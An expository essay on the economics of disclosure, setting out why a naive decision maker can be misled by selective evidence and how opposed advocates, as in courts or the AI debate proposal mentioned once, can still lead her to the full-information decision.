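# Competing Advocates and Naive Decision Makers: When Opposing Interests Bring Out the Truth

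## Disclosure, silence and the naive decision maker

The economic theory of disclosure studies what informed people reveal when they have a stake in a decision that someone else will make. A car salesman, for example, knows the car's faults, and a litigant knows what is in his own files. An advocate, called a sender in formal models, is an informed party who gains from one decision rather than another and chooses what evidence to show. The decision maker, or receiver, is the person who acts on that evidence, such as a judge, a juror or a customer.

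How an advocate can mislead a decision maker depends on whether he can lie. Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Disclosure theory instead assumes verifiable evidence, which an advocate can withhold but cannot fake. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out a standard model, which he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal any of them. He may not misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising, so he can mislead her only by omission. He may be as vague as he likes. If the product is excellent, he can truthfully say that it "meets or exceeds" some modest standard, and the buyer has to decide what to infer from such a guarded remark.

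### The arbiter and the plaintiff

Suppose an arbiter must award a plaintiff his true damages. Before the hearing, she knows only that they are equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The plaintiff knows the exact amount. He can prove it at no cost or say nothing, and he wants the highest award he can get. The arbiter wants to be accurate, so when she is unsure, she awards the average of the amounts she thinks possible.

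She might begin by awarding 50, the average over all cases, when a plaintiff stays silent. A plaintiff with damages of 80 would then prove them and receive 80, and every other plaintiff above 50 would also do better with proof. Only those below 50 stay silent, and their damages average 25. An arbiter who works this out lowers her award after silence to 25. Plaintiffs between 25 and 50 now do better by proving their damages, which leaves a silent group with an average of 12.5, and the next round brings the award down to 6.25. The same thing happens at any positive award. If silence earns *a*, the silent plaintiffs are those with damages below *a*, and their average is *a*/2, which is smaller than *a* unless *a* is zero.

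Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling. It ends with every plaintiff who has any damages proving them, and with the arbiter awarding 0 to any plaintiff who stays silent. The arbiter therefore learns everything the plaintiff knows, an outcome called full revelation. She can learn this without investigating, as long as she is sceptical, meaning that she assumes whatever an advocate withholds is unfavourable to him.

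Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A plaintiff with damages of *x* can always secure *x* by proving it, so he never settles for less. If the arbiter's awards are right on average, given what she sees, she cannot be overpaying anyone, because no plaintiff is underpaid to offset the excess. Every award must therefore equal the true damages. The proof depends on her awards being right on average, so it fails for a naive arbiter, whose awards are not.

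The naive decision maker assumes that silence carries no information, so she keeps awarding 50 whenever she hears no evidence. The plaintiff proves every loss above 50 and hides every loss below it. The hidden losses average 25, so she overpays silent plaintiffs by 25 on average. They make up half of all cases, so the average overpayment across all cases is 12.5. A plaintiff who has suffered no loss collects 50. All her errors are overpayments, because plaintiffs who are owed more than 50 prove it.

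### What makes an inference naive

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) gives an exact definition of naivety. Its "fully cursed" player correctly predicts how often other people take each action, but she sees no connection between what they do and what they know, so watching them act doesn't change her beliefs. A naive arbiter may thus know that half of all plaintiffs say nothing, but wrongly assume that the silent half has the same damages, on average, as the half that speaks. Eyster and Rabin apply the idea to politicians with something to hide. Voters may fail to think the worst of a silent candidate because they believe that good candidates keep quiet too.

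Naivety also comes in degrees. Eyster and Rabin measure it by a number χ between 0 (fully rational) and 1 (fully cursed). In the damages case, the arbiter's estimate after silence is χ times the average over all plaintiffs plus (1 − χ) times the average over those who are really silent:

*a* = 50χ + (1 − χ)*a*/2, which gives *a* = 100χ/(1 + χ).

An arbiter halfway between full naivety and full scepticism awards about 33 after silence. A third of plaintiffs then hide their figures, and she overpays by about 5.6 on average across all cases, less than half as much as a fully naive arbiter. The average overpayment is *a*²/200, where *a* is the award after silence, so even partial scepticism reduces it considerably.

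Silence is only the most obvious form of omission. A plaintiff with fifty repair estimates and room in his brief for three will submit the highest three, and the arbiter will see no sign that the other forty-seven are missing. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concealment, which leaves a visible blank, from selection, which does not. Its naive receiver takes both at "face value", learning nothing from a blank and treating the selected items as if they were picked at random. Scepticism helps less against selection than against concealment. Milgrom showed that a sceptical buyer who can take in only a few items will assume that the missing ones are no better than the worst she has seen, but she still doesn't learn what they were. With enough estimates to choose from, almost any plaintiff can find three impressive ones, so even a perfectly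 rational arbiter learns almost nothing from them.

Naive inference is easily confused with other failings, but a second advocate may correct one and not another. Ignorance of the subject does not prevent unravelling, since the sceptical arbiter starts out knowing nothing about this plaintiff's losses and ends up knowing everything. Ignorance of what evidence exists is more serious, because Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." If some plaintiffs have lost their receipts, silence may be innocent, and a rational arbiter will award something above zero after it. She is uninformed rather than naive, and an opponent who knew what was in the files could help her.

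A biased prior belief is a separate problem. An arbiter might wrongly think, for example, that damages are usually about 70. If she is sceptical, the error does no harm, because silence still leads her to lower her estimate to zero, so long as she regards low figures as possible. If she is naive, she awards 70 after silence, plaintiffs hide everything below that, and the average overpayment across all cases rises from 12.5 to 24.5. Conclusive proof from either side would correct her in both cases. But if the evidence only shifts the odds, her bias could still affect the decision after both sides had disclosed all their evidence.

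An arbiter who cannot understand the evidence would make the wrong decision even with it in front of her. A second advocate who gives her more evidence helps only if he can also explain it.

An experiment without any advocate shows that naive inference is separate from this sort of incapacity. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) had subjects estimate the average of fifteen numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Six of the fifteen served as clues, one for the subject and one for each of five computer players. Players with clues above 100 formed one group and players with clues below 100 the other, and a subject saw mainly the clues of his own group. Everyone knew this rule. In one round, where the true average was 106, the subject held 130 and saw three other players' clues of 130, 150 and 110. The two missing clues had to come from the low group, where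 the average is 70. Including them at that value gives an estimate of 110, while ignoring them gives 130.

Some subjects corrected fully for the missing clues, but many others gave exactly the average of the visible ones. When Enke asked directly what a missing clue was worth, a large majority answered correctly. They knew how to make the correction but had not thought to do it. Drawing their attention to the unseen players led most of them to the right answer, while hardly anyone revised after seeing the estimates of two other participants with the same information. This suggests that an opponent who merely disagrees may not change a naive judge's mind. An opponent who discloses the missing item spares her the need to reason about what is absent.

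### Does silence fool people?

Voluntary disclosure is patchy outside the laboratory. Many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law made them, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) starts from these cases, among others. Such cases do not prove that customers are naive, since disclosure may be costly or customers may already know the undisclosed information. Jin and colleagues therefore built a game without either complication.

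A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or skip. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high, regardless of the secret number. If unravelling holds, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender skips. The main sessions had 324 subjects, who each played 45 rounds with changing partners. Some kept one role while others switched between the two, and one group learned the secret number after every round.

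| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| True average after silence, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

Unravelling was only partial. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than nine times in ten, but they hid most of their 1s and at least half of their 2s. Given how receivers behaved, hiding a 2 earned senders more than reporting it. Senders seem to have known this, since those in fixed roles estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers understood senders much less well. In the same sessions, they believed that senders reported a 2 about 27 percent of the time,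 when the real rate was 42 percent. They overestimated how often senders hid middling numbers, which is the error Eyster and Rabin describe.

A fully naive receiver would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so receivers were on average only partly naive. Most individuals, however, were estimated to be close to either fully naive or not naive at all. Jin and colleagues also checked whether confusion or generosity towards senders could explain the guesses. They measured both tendencies in rounds where the receiver could see the number, then used them to predict the guesses after silence. These predictions were off by more than one unit on average. Allowing for naive beliefs cut the error to a quarter of a unit or less. The degree of naivety is harder to estimate. In the fixed-role sessions, the estimated weight on fully naive beliefs could be anywhere from 4 to 59 percent.

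The mistake was hard to correct. Receivers' errors hardly shrank when Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one extra guess, and over-guessing persisted in further sessions with ten secret numbers instead of five. Giving receivers statistics on how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference. Receivers nearly closed the gap by the end when they got immediate feedback on their own guesses after every round. Few real decision makers get such feedback. For example, an arbiter who overpays a silent plaintiff will not normally find out afterwards what the plaintiff was hiding.

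Farina and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 414 students and extended it to cases where the sender selects which evidence to show. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow, saw some lettered balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver one ball or up to three. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher her estimate was. When the sender could have shown every ball but showed none, receivers' estimates were about 10 to 15 percentage points too high. When he chose from a pool of ten or fifty balls, their errors were similar in size in most treatments. Receivers were more sceptical when the pool was larger, but not sceptical enough. A minority of senders gave up some earnings by holding back balls that suggested red when the urn was yellow.

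Compelling disclosure, the obvious legal remedy, can work against silence if someone can enforce it, but it does little to stop senders from selecting which evidence to show. Senders with large pools already showed nearly as many balls as the rules allowed, and a rule requiring the full number would still have let them choose the best ones.

Another remedy relies on the defendant, who pays the extra 12.5 that the naive arbiter awards. If he also knows the true damages and can prove them, he has every reason to reveal the figure that the plaintiff hid. Courts that leave the evidence to the parties rely on something like this, and so do proposals for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. But Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between advocates does not generally suffice when the decision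 maker is unsophisticated. Under what conditions can a second advocate replace the scepticism that a naive arbiter lacks?

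## Why opposed interests can do the work of scepticism

Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision maker may not need competition if she reasons strategically and knows both what the facts might be and what each party wants. If she doesn't reason strategically or lacks this knowledge, competition can still be enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

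Scepticism requires the decision maker to know which way an advocate leans. Suppose the arbiter's only witness is a surveyor who knows the exact damages, and the arbiter believes he is equally likely to favour the plaintiff or the defendant. A surveyor who favours the plaintiff hides low figures, and one who favours the defendant hides high ones. The hidden figures average 50 whatever she awards when he stays silent, so even a perfectly rational arbiter awards 50 and unravelling never starts. The surveyor stays silent in half of all cases, and in those cases her award is wrong by 25 on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

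### Adding a defendant

Now suppose the defendant, who pays the award, attends the hearing and can prove the true damages as easily as the plaintiff can. The naive arbiter awards 50 if neither presents evidence. If the damages are 80, the plaintiff proves them and gains 30. If they are 20, the plaintiff keeps quiet, but the defendant proves them and saves 30. If they are exactly 50, neither has a reason to present evidence, and the award is correct.

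The same reasoning works for any other figure. Let *a* be the award if both parties stay silent and *x* the true damages. The plaintiff proves *x* when it is above *a*, and the defendant proves it when it is below. Either way the arbiter awards *x*, even if her prior belief about damages is badly wrong.

| Arbiter | Award after silence | Average overpayment with the plaintiff alone | Cases the plaintiff proves, with both present | Cases the defendant proves, with both present |
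|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sceptical | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Halfway between sceptical and naive | 33 | 5.6 | 67% | 33% |
| Naive | 50 | 12.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Naive, and wrongly expects damages of 70 | 70 | 24.5 | 30% | 70% |

With both parties present, the average overpayment is zero in every row. The arbiter's mistakes now affect only who has to produce the proof.

This does not depend on the defendant being more honest than the plaintiff. If he were the only party at the hearing, he would prove every loss below 50 and hide every loss above it, and the naive arbiter would underpay by 12.5 on average.

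Vague statements help neither party. A plaintiff with damages of 20 might choose to prove only that he lost "at least 20". An arbiter who took this at face value would award 60, the midpoint between 20 and 100. The defendant would then prove the exact figure and bring the award down to 20. Whenever a true but incomplete statement leaves the arbiter with the wrong figure, one of the two parties gains by supplying what is missing.

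The parties need to foresee what the decision maker will do. Suppose the damages are 30, and the plaintiff expects her to award 50 if both parties stay silent, while the defendant expects her to award 20. Both stay silent because each expects to gain, but at least one of them is wrong about what she will award. She can avoid this problem by announcing a provisional award and inviting objections before she makes it final.

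### The proof and its premises

The general argument is short. Let θ stand for the facts, which the advocates know. Let *d*\*(θ) be the full-information decision, the one she would make if she knew θ, and let *u*ᵢ(*d*, θ) be the value of decision *d* to advocate *i*. The argument needs two assumptions:

- Opposed interests: for all facts θ and every decision *d* other than *d*\*(θ), there is at least one advocate *i* for whom *u*ᵢ(*d*\*(θ), θ) > *u*ᵢ(*d*, θ).
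- Decisive proof: each advocate can, at no cost, present evidence that exists only when θ is true, and the decision maker then chooses *d*\*(θ), whatever anyone else has said.

In an equilibrium, no advocate can gain by changing only his own behaviour. Suppose that in some equilibrium the facts are θ, but the advocates' statements lead the decision maker to choose *d* instead of the full-information decision *d*\*(θ). Because the advocates' interests are opposed, at least one of them prefers *d*\*(θ) to *d*. That advocate has decisive proof and can get *d*\*(θ) by presenting it. He would gain by changing his statement, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The decision maker therefore makes the full-information decision in every equilibrium. At least one equilibrium exists, because if both advocates prove everything, neither can change the decision by going silent.

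This version applies to advocates who do not randomise. If they do randomise, and care only about the expected sum of money, the same reasoning shows only that the awards are right on average for each level of damages.

The proof does not depend on the decision maker's prior belief or on how she interprets silence. She does not need to know which outcome each advocate prefers. Unlike Milgrom's proof for a single advocate, this one applies to a naive decision maker, because the advocate who would lose from her error has a reason to correct it.

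Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Opposed interests. Whenever the decision departs from the full-information one, at least one advocate would gain by correcting it.
2. Informed advocates. The advocate who would gain knows the facts and can tell that the decision maker is about to get them wrong. As Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, point out, most models with several advocates go further and assume that all the informed ones know exactly the same things.
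3. Available proof. He has evidence that settles the matter and does not merely shift the odds.
4. Negligible cost. Presenting the evidence costs him less than he gains from the correction. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, adding a second advocate can harm the decision maker, even if he opposes the first.
5. No faking. Nobody can produce proof of something untrue. When sources can misreport at a cost, a second source can challenge the first but may also add distortions of its own, as Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, explain.
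6. A decision maker who understands the proof and acts on it. She can be naive about what is missing, but she has to follow what she sees. She must also be able to find it, so an opponent must not be able to bury it under irrelevant material. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, make the same assumption in their own model, where no sender can drown out the others with useless messages.

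The first five premises have to hold for the same advocate in the same case. If only the plaintiff has a copy of a low repair bill and only the defendant has a motive to show it, the bill stays hidden. A legal right to demand the other side's documents can let the defendant get the bill and show it.

### How opposed the interests must be

Opposing interests are easiest to secure when only two decisions are possible. If one advocate wants a conviction and the other wants an acquittal, any wrong verdict is bad for one of them. It doesn't matter if one cares far more than the other, as long as each cares enough to speak.

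When there are more than two options, rivals can both want the decision maker to make the same mistake. Suppose two contractors are bidding to build a bridge, and both know that the town does not need one. Each would expose the flaws in the other's bid, but neither gains by telling the council to cancel the project, since a losing bidder gets nothing whether or not the bridge is built.

Opposition can also fail when someone outside the hearing bears the cost. Suppose the defendant's insurer pays the first 60 of any award and takes no part in the hearing. The naive arbiter's award of 50 then costs the defendant nothing, so he has no reason to prove a lower figure. Her awards are too high by 12.5 on average, the same as if he were absent. An arbiter who awarded 70 after silence would do better, because the defendant would owe 10 himself and would prove any figure below 70. Letting the insurer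 conduct the defence is more reliable.

The other favourable case that Milgrom and Roberts identify, in which the decision maker wants to advance the parties' own welfare, may seem to have little to do with conflict. But it satisfies the same condition. Suppose a head teacher is dividing a budget between two departments and wants the division that gives them the greatest combined benefit. If she chooses *d* when the best choice is *d*\*, then

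*u*₁(*d*\*, θ) + *u*₂(*d*\*, θ) > *u*₁(*d*, θ) + *u*₂(*d*, θ).

The left-hand side can be larger only if at least one department does better under *d*\*. That department has a reason to show her the facts, even if the two departments are on excellent terms. The argument works for any goal that rises with each party's benefit, not just for the sum. But everyone whose welfare counts has to be represented. The council choosing between bridge contractors doesn't meet this condition, because its goal is to serve the taxpayers and no advocate at the meeting represents them.

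### Right decisions without full knowledge

The proof shows that the decision maker makes the full-information decision, but not that she learns everything the advocates know. That outcome, called full revelation, requires a stronger condition. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's statement of Milgrom and Roberts's result, full revelation is the only equilibrium if, for every possible set of facts, some advocate wants those facts known.

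In the damages example, reaching the correct decision and learning all the facts almost coincide, because every figure calls for a different award. They can differ when the decision is coarser. Suppose the arbiter must decide only whether a claim may proceed, the law requires damages above 50, and she dismisses the claim if she hears no evidence. A plaintiff who has lost more than 50 proves it. If he has lost less, the defendant is happy with the dismissal and the plaintiff cannot prevent it, so both may stay silent. Every decision is correct, but she may never learn whether a plaintiff whose claim she dismissed had lost 5 or 45. If she instead allowed claims to proceed by default, the defendant would prove the low figures, and she might never learn the high ones.

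*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), a theoretical paper on two senders with conflicting aims, uses verifiable evidence as a benchmark. That benchmark has an equilibrium in which at least one sender always discloses truthfully, and the decision maker does as well as if she had known everything from the start.

A decision maker can also choose well without learning everything when advocates commission studies instead of disclosing what they already know. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) models advocates whose interests are exactly opposed, so that whatever one gains the others lose. If the decision maker has a limited set of actions, she nearly always learns enough to take the best one. But she is certain to learn all the facts only if every possible state of the world calls for a different action.

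The gap matters to anyone who later uses the record for another purpose. An insurer who wants to estimate typical losses would find nothing useful in the dismissed claims. The naive arbiter sees no evidence and applies her default, so she may not realise that her dismissals are sound. An observer who understood the parties' motives could work out that each dismissed plaintiff had lost no more than 50, because he would have proved a larger loss.

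### When advocates can prove only part of what they know

The assumption that parties can prove what they know is a strong one. A litigant may know exactly what happened but have only a few documents to prove it. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi showed that full revelation is possible in equilibrium even when the parties can prove very little.

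Knowing that the truth can come out in equilibrium is not much help to a decision maker who does not know what the advocates want or how they behave. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) therefore looks for "robust inference rules", which lead her to the whole truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. The speakers send their messages in sequence and have limited ability to prove their claims. Lipman and Seppi give the exact conditions under which such rules exist. If she knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

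A variation on the damages case illustrates how partial proof can be enough. The plaintiff has receipts that can prove a lower limit on his loss, and the defendant has a survey that can prove an upper limit, but neither can prove the exact figure alone. The arbiter naively awards the midpoint of whatever range the evidence leaves open. If the plaintiff were alone, he would prove that he lost at least *x*, his true loss, and she would award (*x* + 100)/2, which is too much by 25 on average. With both present, the plaintiff proves a lower limit *y* and the defendant an upper limit *z*, and she awards (*y* + *z*)/2. The plaintiff gains by raising *y* and the defendant by lowering *z*, each as far as the truth allows, which is *x*. She therefore awards the exact loss without any scepticism.

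In the other variation, the plaintiff has no proof and names a figure for his loss, which may be false. The defendant can disprove an exaggerated figure, perhaps with a photograph of an undamaged roof, but he cannot prove the true one. The arbiter awards whatever the plaintiff claims unless the defendant disproves it, in which case she awards nothing. The plaintiff therefore receives nothing if he exaggerates and less than he is owed if he understates his loss. His best choice is to tell the truth, which the defendant cannot disprove, so the arbiter is right to believe every claim that is not disproved.

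This result depends on how she treats a claim that the defendant has disproved. If she drops the penalty and goes back to awarding 50, a plaintiff who has lost 10 can claim 90, let the defendant disprove it, and still collect 50. Every plaintiff with a loss below 50 can do the same, so her average overpayment returns to 12.5. When proof is only partial, she may need a good rule as well as opposing parties, but she still does not have to guess what anyone is hiding.

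### When advocates choose what to find out

The advocates discussed so far knew the facts from the start. But in practice, lawyers decide which experts to hire, and drug companies decide which trials to run. Gentzkow and Kamenica study senders who begin with no private information and choose which tests to carry out. The tests cost nothing, and everyone sees the results, so the receiver never has to guess what a sender's silence means, and she draws correct conclusions from what she sees. They ask how much evidence the senders produce when they compete, compared with when they collude.

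Competition can produce less information. In an example from *Competition in Persuasion*, two companies each sell a drug, and each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Before anyone knows the results, each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its drug works for them. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

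| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If company 1 alone reveals, it attracts the one patient in five for whom its drug works well, including some who would otherwise have bought nothing. But patients who always buy something switch to the untested rival if they find that company 1's drug does not work well for them, so company 1's share falls from 25 to 20 percent. If company 2 reveals, company 1 again does better by revealing nothing, because its share is then 40 percent instead of 34. Both companies therefore reveal nothing when they compete, but they would inform their patients if they colluded, because each sells more when both reveal.

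The companies' interests conflict sharply enough, but each company can provide evidence only about its own drug. If company 1 could test company 2's drug, it would, because its share would rise from 25 to 40 percent. Full revelation would then be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this observation into a general condition. They call a setting "Blackwell-connected" if each sender, whatever the others do, can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that the group could produce. Competition then never leaves the receiver with less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want. In any setting that fails the condition, competition leaves her with less for some sender preferences. So if companies can each test both drugs, a joint venture may reduce what patients learn but cannot increase it. If each company can test only its own drug, a joint venture may increase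 what patients learn.

When senders with directly opposed interests can choose from a wide enough range of tests, they usually reveal everything. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the analysis to senders who see their results privately and may withhold them, although the receiver knows which tests they ran. Ravindran and Cui reach a similar result for senders whose tests are independent, as when rival lobbyists commission separate reports.

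The argument resembles the proof for advocates who already know the facts. Any sender can reveal everything and guarantee himself the payoff from full revelation. Since one sender's gain is another's loss, no sender can do better than that in equilibrium. If some uncertainty remains, at least one sender can usually find a test that shifts the receiver's beliefs to his advantage, so this is not an equilibrium. The exception is a sender whose payoff rises in strict proportion to the receiver's belief. New evidence does not change a rational person's belief on average, so no test helps or harms him on average, and he may leave the receiver uninformed.

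Timing can also matter. Gentzkow and Kamenica's main results assume that all senders act at once. If they take turns, a sender may withhold something he would like the receiver to know, because revealing it would provoke further disclosures that leave him worse off. A defendant who can prove the exact damages doesn't face this risk, since the plaintiff has nothing left to add.

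## How one-sided evidence from two sides can cancel out

A defendant who can prove the exact damages ends the dispute with one document, but in many disputes no such document exists. Each side instead collects test results, expert opinions or customer complaints that only shift the odds. It pays for all of them but shows only the ones that help its case. A naive jury then sees a misleading selection of evidence from both sides rather than from just one.

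Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, found that such a jury can still get the answer right. In their idealised civil trial, both litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and present only part of it. The jury begins with a bias and mistakes what it sees for a random sample, but it still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

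### Counting faulty tiles

Suppose a builder sues a supplier over a large delivery of roof tiles. The builder deserves 100 if every tile is faulty, and proportionately less if some are sound. 70 percent are faulty, so the right award is 70. Both sides know this, but neither can prove it directly. Either can pick a tile at random, pay a laboratory 1 to test it, and then show the jury the result or hide it. Neither can fake a result. The jury considers only the results it is shown, and awards 100 times the share of those tiles that are faulty.

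If the supplier offers no evidence, the builder needs only one faulty tile. He finds it after one or two tests and collects 100.

Now let the supplier compete. Let *t* be the true share of faulty tiles, *c* the cost of a test and *S* the sum at stake. The builder shows *m* faulty tiles, and each costs him *c*/*t* on average, because he has to test 1/*t* tiles to find one. The supplier shows *n* sound tiles at *c*/(1 − *t*) each. The award is *Sm*/(*m* + *n*). Each side keeps adding tiles until the next one would change the award by no more than it costs:

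- Builder: *Sn*/(*m* + *n*)² = *c*/*t*
- Supplier: *Sm*/(*m* + *n*)² = *c*/(1 − *t*)

Dividing the supplier's condition by the builder's gives *m*/*n* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so the faulty share of the tiles shown is exactly *t*. The builder shows *m* = *St*²(1 − *t*)/*c* faulty tiles, and the supplier shows *n* = *St*(1 − *t*)²/*c* sound ones. With *t* = 0.7, *S* = 100 and *c* = 1, *m* is 14.7 and *n* is 6.3 (treating tiles as divisible). Each side spends 21, and the award is 70.

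In *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, Gong and McAfee use the same contest as a simplified version of Froeb and Kobayashi's 1993 game and arrive at the same formulas. In their version, the share of evidence is the plaintiff's chance of winning the whole claim. They note that it could equally be the fraction of the claim he receives, because the parties care only about the expected sum.

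This works because the tiles each side shows make up for the ones the other hides. Each side tests 21 tiles. On average, the builder shows 14.7 faulty tiles and hides 6.3 sound ones, while the supplier shows 6.3 sound tiles and hides 14.7 faulty ones. The jury therefore sees 21 tiles with the same make-up as 21 chosen at random, so it is right about what the sample contains even though it is wrong about how the tiles were chosen.

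This depends on both sides testing equally hard, and the jury's rule gives them reason to. If the builder shows 1 percent more faulty tiles, the award rises by as much as it would fall if the supplier showed 1 percent more sound ones. Each side therefore has reason to spend the same amount on testing, even though sound tiles are harder to find.

The builder and the supplier together spend 42 to divide 100, a kind of waste familiar from Gordon Tullock's work on contests. They may be able to avoid it by settling. A trial would leave the builder with 49 after costs and cost the supplier 91 in total, so both would gain from any settlement between those figures. Gong and McAfee assume that the parties split the gain equally, which puts the settlement at 70.

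### When the jury starts out biased

Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes how Froeb and Kobayashi represented the jury's bias as a prior belief with a beta distribution, which the jury updates on the evidence. Such a jury behaves as if it had seen *a* faulty tiles and *b* sound ones before the trial, and it awards *S*(*a* + *m*)/(*a* + *b* + *m* + *n*).

Each side now cares about the total on its side of the scale, including the imaginary tiles. The conditions for stopping are the same as before, with *a* + *m* in place of *m* and *b* + *n* in place of *n*. The totals are therefore still 14.7 and 6.3, and the award is still 70. The side that the jury favours has a head start, so it does less work.

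That holds only while both sides have something to add. In the table, every biased jury expects 20 percent of the tiles to be faulty, but some hold that belief more firmly than others.

| Imaginary tiles (faulty, sound) | Faulty tiles the builder shows | Sound tiles the supplier shows | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 6.3 | 70 |
| 1, 4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 70 |
| 2, 8 | 13.7 | 0 | 66 |
| 4, 16 | 13.5 | 0 | 52 |
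| 10, 40 | 2.9 | 0 | 24 |

When the jury imagines more than 6.3 sound tiles, the supplier would like to take some back but can't, so he offers no evidence, and the builder finds it too expensive to fully make up the difference. Imagined tiles distort small claims most, because the parties show fewer real tiles when less is at stake. With only 10 in dispute, a jury that imagines one faulty tile and four sound ones would award the builder 24 percent of his claim.

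Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, accept that the bias disappears while both sides are producing evidence, but note that people also decide whether to go to court at all. Strong prior beliefs worsen the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and that defendants choose to fight. The tile contest shows how this can happen even when every award is correct. Suppose only 10 percent of the tiles are faulty and filing a suit costs 5. Before an unbiased jury, the builder would win 10 but spend 9 on tests and 5 on filing, so he does not sue. If the jury instead has a prior worth a single tile, nine tenths of it faulty, the award is still 10, but the builder no longer has to test anything. He files, and the supplier bears the cost of showing that most tiles are sound.

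Farmer and Pecorino also tried another form of bias, which generally does affect the outcome. Botelho describes it as multiplicative, meaning that the jury misjudges the weight of the evidence itself. If the jury counts each of the builder's tiles double, both sides still test the same number, but the ratio of 7 to 3 becomes 14 to 3 and the award rises to 82. The other side can outweigh a head start of a few imaginary tiles, but more evidence doesn't correct this bias, because the jury doubles every extra faulty tile too.

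Suspicion can have the same effect as bias if it falls on only one side. A jury that halves the weight of everything it hears from both sides still awards 70, since the ratio is unchanged. If it halves the weight of the builders' tiles alone, the award falls to 54. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models an arbitrator who instead reasons about what a party may have hidden, in a dispute where both parties pay to look for evidence and may withhold some. When one party shows a single item and the other is silent, she weighs the chance that a more revealing item exists and that the first party left it out. To do this, she needs to know how often such items exist and how hard the party looked for them, which the naive jury does not.

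### When one side can afford more evidence

The rate of exchange can also be unfair when one side pays less per test. Suppose the builder has his own laboratory and can test a tile for 0.5, while the supplier still pays 1. The two sides again spend equal sums, about 14.5 each, which buys the builder 29 tests and the supplier 14.5. The jury sees 20.4 faulty tiles and 4.4 sound ones, and it awards 82. In general, the odds implied by the award equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the supplier's cost per test to the builder's. A larger claim brings more tiles to court, but the share of them that are faulty gets no closer to the true share.

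A tight budget does similar harm. If each test costs either side 1 but the supplier has only 7 to spend, he finds 2.1 sound tiles. The builder can then cut back to about 14 tests and still collect 83.

In *On the Economics of Trials*, Daughety and Reinganum (1998) study unequal resources with a different kind of evidence. Each side hires experts one at a time to estimate the damages, stops when it has an estimate it likes, and presents only that one. The court, which cannot tell how many experts either side consulted, awards the average of the two figures. Suppose the true damages are 50 and an expert is equally likely to name any figure from 0 to 100. If each expert costs 1, the plaintiff's chosen estimate averages 90 and the defendant's averages 10. The exaggerations cancel, and the average award is 50. If the plaintiff pays 4 per expert while the defendant still pays 1, the plaintiff's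 chosen estimate averages 80, and the average award falls to 45.

Here too, the side that can search more cheaply wins more than it should, but the effect is smaller. Halving the plaintiff's cost raises the award from 50 to only 51.5, whereas the same advantage raises it from 50 to 67 in the tile contest when half the tiles are faulty. Averaging limits the effect because no expert's figure can exceed 100, however many experts the plaintiff can afford to consult.

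Daughety and Reinganum find a further imbalance in trials that decide liability before damages. A defendant found liable pays the award plus the costs of the later hearing, while the plaintiff receives the award minus his own costs. The defendant therefore has more at stake and searches harder. In the tile contest, if both sides expected to spend 20 on a later hearing, the builder would stand to gain 80 and the supplier to lose 120. The builder's share would fall from 70 to 61 percent, even with identical laboratories and a jury that treats both sides alike. Daughety and Reinganum think that in product liability cases most of these effects favour the manufacturer, who probably also pays less for evidence than an injured customer.

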